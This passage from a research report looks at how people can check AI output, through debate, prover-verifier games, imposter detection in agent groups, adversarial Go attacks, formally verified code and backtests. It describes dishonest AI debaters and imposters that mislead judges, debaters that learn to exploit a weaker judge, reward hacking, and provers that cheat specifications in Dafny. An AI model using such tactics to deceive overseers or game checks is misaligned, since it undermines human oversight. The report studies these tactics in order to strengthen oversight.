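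A verifier as large as the prover stopped becoming more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover. Verifiers of every size learned from problems with known answers, which exist for school mathematics but not for thirty-year investment plans.

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day extend such games to longer conversations. They show that when the prover sends only one message, training can go wrong even with ideal players, because the best outcome under the game's rules need not be a valid proof system. Longer conversations and a second prover extend what the verifier can check, as in interactive proofs generally. They test their protocols on deciding whether two small networks match after a renaming and whether computer code meets its specification.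 Matching networks have a short certificate, the renaming itself. A faulty program also has one, an input on which it fails, but a correct program usually has no comparable evidence that it works on every input.

These results describe what ideal players could achieve, and a trained verifier gives much weaker guarantees. Training normally reduces the average error over a sample of inputs. A verifier that is wrong about 1 per cent of programs may be wrong about the same ones every time, and a dishonest prover that writes the programs itself can aim for those. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore also consider training against the worst case, though they can measure worst-case error only on the examples they have.

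Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 with self-proving models. They train only the prover and use a fixed, hand-designed verifier. For example, a prover can show that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 by pointing out that 6 divides both and that 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. Any number that divides 84 and 30 must then also divide 6, so no common divisor is larger. If the verifier is sound, no training can produce a prover that can convince the verifier of a false claim, so an experiment only has to measure how often the prover proves true claims. But the method needs a suitable proof system, and the known ones for winning strategies require far too much computation from the prover.

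### Debates with and without hidden evidence

In a small experiment in their 2018 debate proposal, Irving and colleagues had a program recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 per cent when two debaters arguing for different digits took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. Six pixels are not a certificate, because a dishonest debater without an opponent could choose six that suit the wrong digit.

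Later experiments used questions about stories, where a short quotation is often decisive evidence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't make judges more accurate. A year later, Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate did better than consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between strong language models also helped weaker models judge in this setting. But when Kenton and colleagues gave the judge the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier gains therefore probably came from debaters passing on evidence rather than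 from the judge reasoning better about it.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate with a judge that could see everything. They used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a hidden rule has changed them, and the solver must work out the result for a new grid. One copy of a strong model proposed an answer, another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the proposer's argument, and the proposer was free to argue for the answer it believed was right. The table gives the share of problems each model solved alone and the gain from adding the critic. The score weighs right and wrong answers equally, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

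| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

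The two small differences could easily be due to chance. In the other three pairings, the critic mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong answers by pointing to an input on which a program failed or a grid that didn't fit the proposed rule. The judge could check such a counterexample without solving the problem.

In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also did much less checking itself after seeing the critic's opinion, which it treated as evidence in itself. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both problems before relying on debate, but warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

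A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. These results support using a critic to find counterexamples, but provide little evidence about the long exchanges that a strategic claim might need. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues, in which debate did best for a given difference in strength. In all four games, the overseer succeeded less often as the system it oversaw became stronger.

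Researchers have also begun to train models through debate. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that debate training reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) compared with ordinary training on an AI system's ratings. That year, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The debaters became more accurate but also learned to exploit the judge.

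### Judges who start with a false belief

Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people and several language models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, in three turns of at most 100 words each. About half the judges began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

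People who read a debate improved from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent correct, while those who heard from only one side went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but about half of it could have come without any understanding of the arguments. Of the 92 people who read a debate, 38 were right before it and 53 were right after. If they had all tossed a coin after the debate, about 46 would have been right. With so few people, 53 is not clearly better than chance.

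Groups did best when their members voted separately after reading the debate, with each vote weighted by the person's confidence. These groups improved from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussing the debate before deciding brought no further improvement.

Language models gave mixed results as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that may be due to chance. The researchers also formed panels of seven AI judges and told some to start from the true general belief and others from the false one. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer in 16.5 per cent of cases but a wrong one in only 8.6 per cent. On panels of different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. Discussion among identical judges can spread an error they share, which is the kind of bias the debate theorems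 can't correct.

All these statements concerned facts that a judge could have looked up in a library, and nobody had to predict how a competitor would react. The dishonest debater was also an ordinary model told to defend a false statement. A system trained for years to win such debates might have been more persuasive.

### Chess with dishonest advisers

Chess brings these tests closer to strategic claims. An adviser can prove that a move leads to mate in three by writing out every line, but usually has no such proof that a move gives White a better position. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed training two chess programs to advise a weaker player, one to help the player win and the other to make the player lose. The player wouldn't know which program was giving the advice.

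The proposal raises the question of when to ignore such an adviser altogether. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors and the adviser knows which. Someone with no other information should follow the advice whenever the adviser has more than a 10 per cent chance of being honest, since a random guess is right only one time in ten. In chess, the threshold would be higher because the player already has some ability to judge moves. Miller and colleagues wanted to measure this threshold and see how it changes as the gap in skill widens. They also expected the honest adviser to have trouble, because the best move can look strange to a weaker player and a dishonest adviser can say anything an honest one can.

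Human volunteers tried a version of this. *Deception Chess* describes a game, organised by Zane, in which one honest and two dishonest advisers discussed each move with the player, Alex. By a very rough estimate, Alex had a chess rating of 800 to 900 and the advisers 1500 to 1600. A player rated 700 points below an opponent would expect to score less than 2 points in 100 games. Alex played against a program of intermediate strength.

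Alex won, but afterwards was 70 per cent confident that a dishonest adviser was the honest one. That adviser had gained Alex's trust by giving mostly good advice and had planned to betray it later, but the opposing program's position collapsed too soon. At one point, Zane honestly recommended an aggressive queen move. The dishonest adviser made up a threat to trap the queen, and Alex played a safer move. Analysis after the game showed that the threat was real, so the lie had saved Alex from a serious mistake. Later, Zane suggested a winning simplification, but everyone rejected it because the sacrifice it required looked suspicious, much as Miller and colleagues had feared.

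Alex found it easier to compare the suggested moves than to think of good ones, which fits the idea that checking is easier than finding. But Zane organised only one more game, and that player lost. The player was new to chess, the advisers were rated about 1900, and time was short. A dishonest adviser suggested capturing a rook, and the honest one insisted that this was a terrible blunder. The player captured it and was soon checkmated. Afterwards, this player correctly identified both liars, whereas Alex had won while trusting the wrong adviser. Two games are too few to show how often either happens, and all the advisers were amateurs who sometimes misread the position themselves.

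### A misleading member of a group

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, automated the idea and collected 280 games. Four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro played as a team against a weakened version of Stockfish. On each turn, the full-strength Stockfish selected four moves of different quality, and the models analysed them, discussed them and voted. In some games, one of the four models was an imposter that praised weak moves and criticised strong ones. An automated search had refined the imposter's style of argument over many rounds.

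The table gives the median evaluation at the end of 20 games in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). A positive number means the models were ahead.

| Players | Median result |
|---|---|
| One model alone | 0 |
| Four honest models | +198 |
| Four honest models, warned that an imposter might be present | +46.5 |
| Three honest models and a refined imposter | −284.5 |
| The same, with the warning | +145 |
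| The same, with a separate detector that reports its suspicions to the group | +30.5 |
| The same, with a separate detector that silently expels suspects | +262 |

A single imposter turned a comfortable advantage into a clearly losing position. Replacing one model with a weak but honest player did far less damage, leaving the group at +91, so most of the harm came from deception.

Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that groups should not look for imposters themselves. Their warning made honest models accuse one another, and some accused themselves. But while the warning worsened results by about 150 centipawns when there was no imposter, it improved them by about 430 when there was a refined one. If these medians behaved like averages, the warning would improve results overall whenever more than about a quarter of games contained such an imposter.

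The silent detector did better still, but the comparison isn't exact. The same model was the imposter throughout those games, while in the others the role changed at random from turn to turn. An imposter is also unlikely to make a group stronger than four honest models, so the difference between +262 and +198 is probably noise. The detector was a small language model trained on labelled examples of earlier imposters. It looked for signs of deception in the discussion and did not check whether a move was good. Showing its reports to the group caused new errors. In games with no imposter, honest models that had argued for the best move against the majority gave in 85 per cent of the time after seeing the detector's report, compared with 31 per cent without it.

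The experimenters could score every move because they had a much stronger chess engine. People overseeing their most capable system would have no stronger one to score its output.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

The program KataGo plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. This adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it, but it won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to surpass the best human players. The adversary still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

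In Go, players place stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often drops only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

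Each of these lost games refutes the claim that KataGo beats everyone from positions it considers almost certainly won. The refutation is short, but finding it took a lot of computation. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo, and required being able to query KataGo's network on any position. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness.

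A long winning record could not have ruled out such a weakness. If a program wins 1,000 games in a row against opponents drawn at random from some group, we can be 95 per cent confident that it loses fewer than 0.3 per cent of its games against that group. This limit doesn't apply to an opponent who studies the program and plays in a way that nobody in the group does. For the solved form of poker, researchers could calculate the most that any opponent could win. Go is far too large for that calculation. Finding an opponent that beats a Go program shows that the program can lose at least that often, but failing to find one puts no upper limit on how often it could lose.

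### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training against the improved KataGo, it won 47 per cent of 400 games with a slightly different version of the same attack.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence at a later stage, along with two others. In the second defence, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. Every defence failed against at least one newly trained attacker.

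| Defence | New attack | Positions the defender examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | KataGo needlessly gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 version | a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | the ninth attacker's ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a ring from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
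| Vision transformer | a ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the fourth row won only 4 per cent of its games once the defender examined 4,096 positions per move, and each defender in the nine-round contest learned to beat the attackers it had already met almost every time. But the programs learned to recognise the examples and not the general idea, whereas a human player sees little difference between the new rings and the old ones and can deal with both just as easily.

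Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. The main obstacle they met was that finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. But even if a search found no new attacks, confidence in the program's security would still depend on how good the search was.

Since the transformer shared the weakness, they suspect the cause is self-play, which is how all these programs learn. A program that practises only against itself may never meet an opponent that exploits its blind spots. AI debaters could have the same problem if both are copies of one model, as in the experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues. If one copy makes a false argument, the other may be unable to find the flaw.

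## Machine-checked software and mathematics in use

No winning record can show that a Go program has no weakness, but a short proof can show that an addition program gives the right sum for every pair of numbers. Both claims cover all possible inputs, but the one about addition is easy to prove because the programmer can choose a method of adding that is simple to reason about.

### Programs written to be provable

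In formal verification, a person writes a specification, a programmer writes a program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a separate program checks the proof. This is still rare because writing the proofs takes much more human labour than writing the programs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI systems can write both the programs and the proofs. The paper calls this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", where an AI system writes a program from a plain-language description and nobody proves anything about the result.

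One of their tasks is to add two binary numbers, each given as a list of digits. The specification assumes that both lists contain only 0s and 1s, and requires the result to contain only 0s and 1s and represent their sum. It doesn't mention carrying or any other method. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs of 64-digit binary numbers, and testing a billion pairs a second would take about 10²² years. A proof can instead show that the program handles one column correctly, which takes eight cases (two digits and a carry, each 0 or 1), and that if it is right for n columns, it is right for n + 1.

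Whether an arbitrary program works on all inputs up to a given length is a coNP question, and nobody knows short certificates for all such claims. But in vericoding the prover also picks the program. Bursuc and colleagues let the AI systems rewrite a program if that made the proof easier, so a system only had to find one provable program among the many correct ones. A chess player who can't prove a win can't switch to an easier problem, because the rules and the position are fixed.

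### What the success rates count

The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications for three languages: Dafny, Lean, and Rust with a checker called Verus. Each specification has gaps where the AI system must write the program and the proof. If the checker rejects an attempt, the system receives the error messages and tries again, usually for up to five attempts in total. The main results cover more than 2,000 tasks in each language.

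| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Rust with Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Tegmark, one of the paper's authors, gave the figures in the last column in his 2025 talk. Counting a task as solved if any of nine models solved it is reasonable here, because a user can run all nine and keep whichever answer the checker accepts. Nine investment plans would be much less useful if only one were good and the user couldn't tell which one.

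However, the combined figure is misleading as a measure of progress. Tegmark also said that success at an easier task, proving an existing Dafny program correct, had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. The 68 per cent was the score of one model, Claude 3 Opus, while the 96 per cent again combines the results of several. The best single model reached 89 per cent, still a large improvement.

The gap between the languages comes more from the provers than from the claims they had to prove. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models did worst in Lean because their Lean training data was mostly mathematical theorems rather than code. The languages also differ in what the user has to trust. Dafny relies on a solver to find many of the missing steps, so its users have to trust a much larger program than the 300-line checker that Tegmark describes.

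A dishonest or careless prover can also undermine the specification. In Dafny, anything can be "proved" from a false assumption, and replacing a requirement with the word "true" leaves nothing to prove. Bursuc and colleagues wrote a filter against such tricks, based partly on cheating they had seen in their own experiments, and then inspected a random sample of the successes by hand. In roughly a quarter of the sample, the AI had correctly proved something other than what people wanted, because the specification was too weak (about 9 per cent) or had been distorted by a translation between languages (another 15 per cent).

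A specification can also be accurate but incomplete. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that produced verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming problems. When the researchers translated these programs into Python and ran them on the usual tests, only 6 passed. Of the rest, 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. None gave a wrong answer, which the proofs had ruled out, but the proofs didn't limit running time. Some of the delay may also come from the translation into Python. *SkillForge* (2026), which tests another system for writing verified Dafny programs, reports separately how many pass the checker and how many also behave like a reference program.

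### Mathematics with and without Lean proofs

In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. The company acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish for such problems without expert review. It later announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and said that each result solved a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one.

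On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, or about 156 of 372 if each group has one main result.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, claims and hypotheses. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said it had found the problems in an internal audit.

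Outside checks have been slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London. He went through 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, of which only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the 722 to be correct or repairable, but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

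Those results reverse the usual pattern, in which an answer is easier to check than to find. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro, while a specialist may need far longer to decide whether to believe it. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Suppose it found correct proofs for 300 of them, and the company's checks mistakenly passed 1 per cent of the other 3,700 attempts. The release would then contain 37 false proofs, about 11 per cent of its total. With only 100 failed attempts, it would contain about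 one false proof. A reader therefore has reason to ask how many attempts failed if Lean has not checked a proof, but the number is irrelevant once Lean has accepted it.

### A valid Lean proof of a different argument

In September, OpenAI announced that the same model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to the company, as quoted in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to write it in Lean and verify it. This suggests that producing a machine-checkable proof need not add much to the time spent on the discovery.

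Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the Lean proof with the paper it accompanied and found that the two use different arguments. They illustrate how this can happen with the polynomial

x³ − x² − x + 1,

which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, but the polynomial equals 1. Asked to translate the false proof into Lean, ChatGPT produced a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean check therefore confirmed the theorem and hid the mistake in the original proof.

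A translator that revises its work until Lean accepts it may remove an error in the original proof, or replace a correct argument with an easier one. In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds a function using four extra derivatives (rates of change) of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs five, which makes it weaker. A second bound, on the effect of pressure, has a different form and derivation in Lean.

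Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof, but a mathematician who uses the lemma with four derivatives relies on a step that Lean never checked.

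A single mismatch is easy to confirm. Given a particular lemma, an AI system pointed out the differences in about three minutes, and a specialist could compare the two versions. Showing that a long translation contains no mismatches is much harder. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve.

### Proving the wrong theorem

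On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical object. The company first gave the 1,147-page manuscript only to a committee of five physicists. It later released the Lean code and then, after criticism, the manuscript.

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and a harsh critic of the announcement, argues that the proof does not establish what OpenAI claimed. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he objects to the company describing the result as part of the official million-dollar problem. The proof obtains the theory as a limit of approximations, using a general principle called compactness. In a simple case, compactness implies that infinitely many points on a ruler must crowd together somewhere, but it doesn't show where. The official problem statement excludes such existence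 proofs unless they also establish certain properties of the limit, and Woit says that OpenAI's doesn't.

Lean cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept that every step is valid. Somebody has to compare the theorem in the Lean file with the official problem. According to Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the committee, in its assessments of this material, mainly checked that the Lean code agreed with the claims in the text. This is necessary, but it doesn't show that those claims answer the original question.

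### Verifier's law

The progress in mathematics and programming fits "verifier's law", which the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed in 2025: how easily people can train AI to do a task is proportional to how easily they can check the answers. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei lists five properties that help with training: people agree on what counts as a good answer, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and answers can receive graded scores rather than just a pass or fail. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many answers and training strengthens whatever scored well, so fast and accurate scoring gives the system more to learn from.

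Wei's main evidence is that virtually all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and AI systems have solved most of them. But he says that a benchmark without these properties would struggle to become popular. So his sample contains few tasks that are hard to check, and can't show that AI does worse on them. He also cites AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and scores them automatically, for example to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1. This example shows that quick checking can help a search, but it doesn't include a comparison with tasks that are hard to check.

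The second half of the law, that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify, is hard to refute. If AI never learns to factor 600-digit numbers, a defender can say that the task was impossible. Wei also predicts that AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years, which is easier to test.

Some evidence in this report bears on the law more directly. All three vericoding languages have automatic checkers, yet the best models' success rates ranged from 18 to 68 per cent across them, so other factors matter a great deal. The advances in mathematics don't isolate the effect of checking either, because mathematics also has a vast written record and needs no laboratory work. The experiments by Kirchner and colleagues support a narrower rule, that training improves whatever the checker rewards. When training rewarded only correct final answers,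 the answers improved and the written solutions became harder to read.

The checker may also be wrong. Wei notes that preparing an answer key or a set of tests in advance can make checking easier. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro do this for programming, using tests to decide whether an AI system has fixed a real software problem. OpenAI audited both benchmarks in 2026 and found faulty tests. If a test requires a detail that the task never mentioned, it can reject a correct program, and the benchmark then understates what AI can do. If a test tries too few inputs, it can accept a faulty program, and a system that trains on such tests can learn to write programs that pass the tests without being correct.

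### How common are checkable problems?

Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write. He thinks a layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can see whether photos load, but using the site for an afternoon reveals very little about whether strangers can read private messages, because that depends on everything a stranger might try.

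John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that checking isn't generally easier than producing. NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so examples from NP can't show that most problems are like this. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes. Writing one is easy, but Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program it is given, whether that program halts. Wentworth expects the same difficulty wherever a claim must hold for all cases, or wherever the supplier has an interest in hiding faults.

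Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, and others reply that people judge research they could not have done and choose appliances they could not have built, and are usually right to trust what they get.

Everyday experience is good evidence about ordinary suppliers, but buyers rarely rely on inspection alone. Someone choosing a refrigerator can feel that it is cold but can't see whether a pipe will leak in eight years, so they rely on the experience of earlier customers, the warranty, and the manufacturer's fear of lawsuits. These protections work because most faults appear while buyers can still replace the product or punish the seller. They would help much less against an AI system that could foresee which faults people would notice, or if the first failure were a catastrophe.

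A buyer can insist on a program that comes with a proof, whereas the checker in Wentworth's example must deal with any program it receives. The Rust version of the addition task contains a function that turns a list of digits into a number by removing one digit and then calling itself on the rest. The function includes the claim that the list gets shorter with each call. The checker only has to confirm this to show that the function halts, because a list can't get shorter forever. The buyer would have to reject programs that halt for reasons nobody can prove, but this matters little for most software.

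"For all" claims can be easy to check if the supplier can design the product around the proof. This works for an addition program and perhaps for the encryption in a messaging app such as Signal, which Tegmark's group is trying to verify. But a supplier who must predict how an economy will respond to a tax can't design the economy around a proof.

### People in the specification

Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" would extend formal proofs to what AI systems do in the world. David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, describe three components in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The world model for an addition program can be as simple as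 the rules of the programming language, but the model for an AI system that gives medical advice or controls a power grid has to include people.

An engineer may be able to prove that only the right key can turn a lock, given the exact shape of its parts and the strength of the metal. The proof doesn't apply to a thief with a drill unless the engineer's model includes drills. Even a model that covers every tool leaves out the possibility that someone persuades the owner to open the door. To rule that out, the engineer would also have to model what the owner might believe.

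Andrew Dickson has criticised these proposals, arguing that a proof concerns symbols and applies to the world only as far as the model and measurements behind it are accurate. He thinks the most worrying threats from AI involve systems that are too complex to model in this way, and that nobody could measure their starting conditions in enough detail. More computing power or a better theorem prover would not supply the missing measurements.

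Omohundro and others reply that a proof can be useful without covering the whole world. Engineers can build devices whose behaviour is simple to model, leave wide margins for what they don't know, and use these devices to limit what an AI system can do. For example, a controller could keep a valve from opening beyond a certain point, whatever instructions the controller receives. Engineers could prove that this limit holds without a theory of the AI's intentions or of the people who give the AI orders.

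This reply is convincing for safety requirements that engineers can express as limits on a machine. Dickson's objection still applies if the requirement concerns what happens to people afterwards. A proof that the valve never opens more than halfway doesn't show that halfway is safe for the town downstream. Somebody has to judge that from what they know about the river and how people will respond to a flood warning, and they may be wrong. A plan to make money in a market depends mostly on how people behave, and there may be no exact specification to start from.

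## Financial plans in real markets

Investors who can't get a proof that a plan will make money usually run a backtest, which applies the plan's rules to old prices and adds up the gains and losses. Anyone with the data can repeat the calculation. But a backtest covers only one of the many ways events could have unfolded, and the plan's designer has usually seen that history already.

### How worthless rules pass a backtest

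Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 trading rules that are all worthless, so that each has an even chance of beating the market in any month. The probability that a given rule beats the market in at least 10 of 12 months is 79 in 4,096, or just under 2 per cent. If the rules succeed or fail independently, about 19 of them will have such a year. An investor who sees one of these 19 and doesn't know about the other rules will probably think it has merit.

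The researcher can run a hold-out test by setting aside a second year of prices and using it only to test the rules that did well in the first. This removes most of the lucky rules, but there is still a 31 per cent chance that at least one of the 1,000 does equally well in both years. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) objects that hold-out tests ignore how many rules the researcher tried, and that the researcher often had access to the held-out prices.

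They measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is a rule's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of those returns. A worthless rule has a true ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over one year can easily be 1 or −1. If a researcher tries 10 such rules, the best one has an expected measured ratio of 1.57. To keep the expected best ratio among N worthless rules from exceeding S, it is enough to test them on

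2 ln(N) / S²

years of prices. A more exact version of the formula, with S = 1, gives five years for 45 rules, nearly 11 years for 1,000 and about 24 years for a million. So an investor could allow for the search by demanding a longer record, but only if the researcher reports N. According to Bailey and colleagues, researchers almost never do. Readers of OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts had the same reason to ask about failed attempts.

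To show how convincing the result can look, Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices and searched them for a monthly pattern. They tried 8,800 combinations of the day to enter the market, the time to stay in it, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule entered on the 11th business day of each month and stayed for four days. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.27, and a standard test gave a probability of less than 1 per cent that the true ratio was below zero. Because the prices were random, the rule reflected no real pattern. If such a rule later stops working, its owner may wrongly think that other traders have discovered the pattern.

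Choosing the rule with the best backtest can be worse than choosing one at random. If a rule's total profit tends to drift back towards a long-run level, an unusually good past makes future losses more likely. Bailey and colleagues found this effect in simulated data, and note that the returns of most hedge fund strategies depend on past returns in a similar way.

A dishonest adviser can run the same kind of search on people. The adviser tells half of 10,240 investors that the market will rise next month and the other half that it will fall. Each month, the adviser repeats the split among only those who received the correct forecast. After ten months, 10 investors have received ten correct forecasts in a row.

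A better test is to publish the rule first and then wait for new data, because nobody can fit a rule to prices that don't exist yet. Leinweber and Sisk presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on new data six months later. But six months is a short record, and by then other investors know the rule.

### What happens to published strategies

*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) provides the best measurement of how other investors respond. McLean and Pontiff collected 97 company characteristics that academic studies had found to predict stock returns, such as momentum, the tendency of stocks that have recently risen to keep rising. For each characteristic, they calculated the return from buying the 20% of stocks with the highest predicted returns and betting against the 20% with the lowest.

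Trading on the patterns earned an average of 0.582 per cent a month in the data of the original studies. The return was 26 per cent lower between the end of those data and publication, and 58 per cent lower after publication. A pattern that was only luck should vanish in new data, whether or not anyone has published it. McLean and Pontiff therefore attribute at most 26 per cent to luck, because part of that early fall may come from investors who heard of the result before publication. They attribute at least the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the pattern and traded on it.

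Other evidence supports this explanation. Returns after publication were lower for strategies in stocks that are cheap and easy to trade. Trading in the affected stocks increased, and investors bet more heavily against those with poor predicted returns. However, trading also became cheaper over these decades, which could have eroded the returns even without publication. When McLean and Pontiff compared each strategy with the others in the same month, the declines were 31 per cent before publication and 53 per cent after it, which leaves only about 22 percentage points for publication. In their 2013 draft, which covered 82 characteristics, the corresponding declines were about 10 and 35 per cent. Their estimate of the share due to luck has therefore changed more between versions than their estimate of the effect of publication.

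Researchers disagree about how many published strategies worked. *Backtest Overfitting in Financial Markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) casts doubt on most of them. If most were flukes that had looked about as profitable as the genuine patterns, average returns should have fallen by more than half before publication, but McLean and Pontiff found a much smaller decline. Many could still have been flukes if the genuine patterns were strong. Results also vary by strategy. Earlier work found that the returns to momentum rose after its publication in 1993, while index funds based on two other patterns, company size and low valuation, failed to beat the market.

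On average, then, other investors removed only part of the gain. A verifier who accepted one of these strategies based on an honest backtest would have correctly identified a real pattern but misjudged how much the strategy would earn.

### Backtests that leak the future

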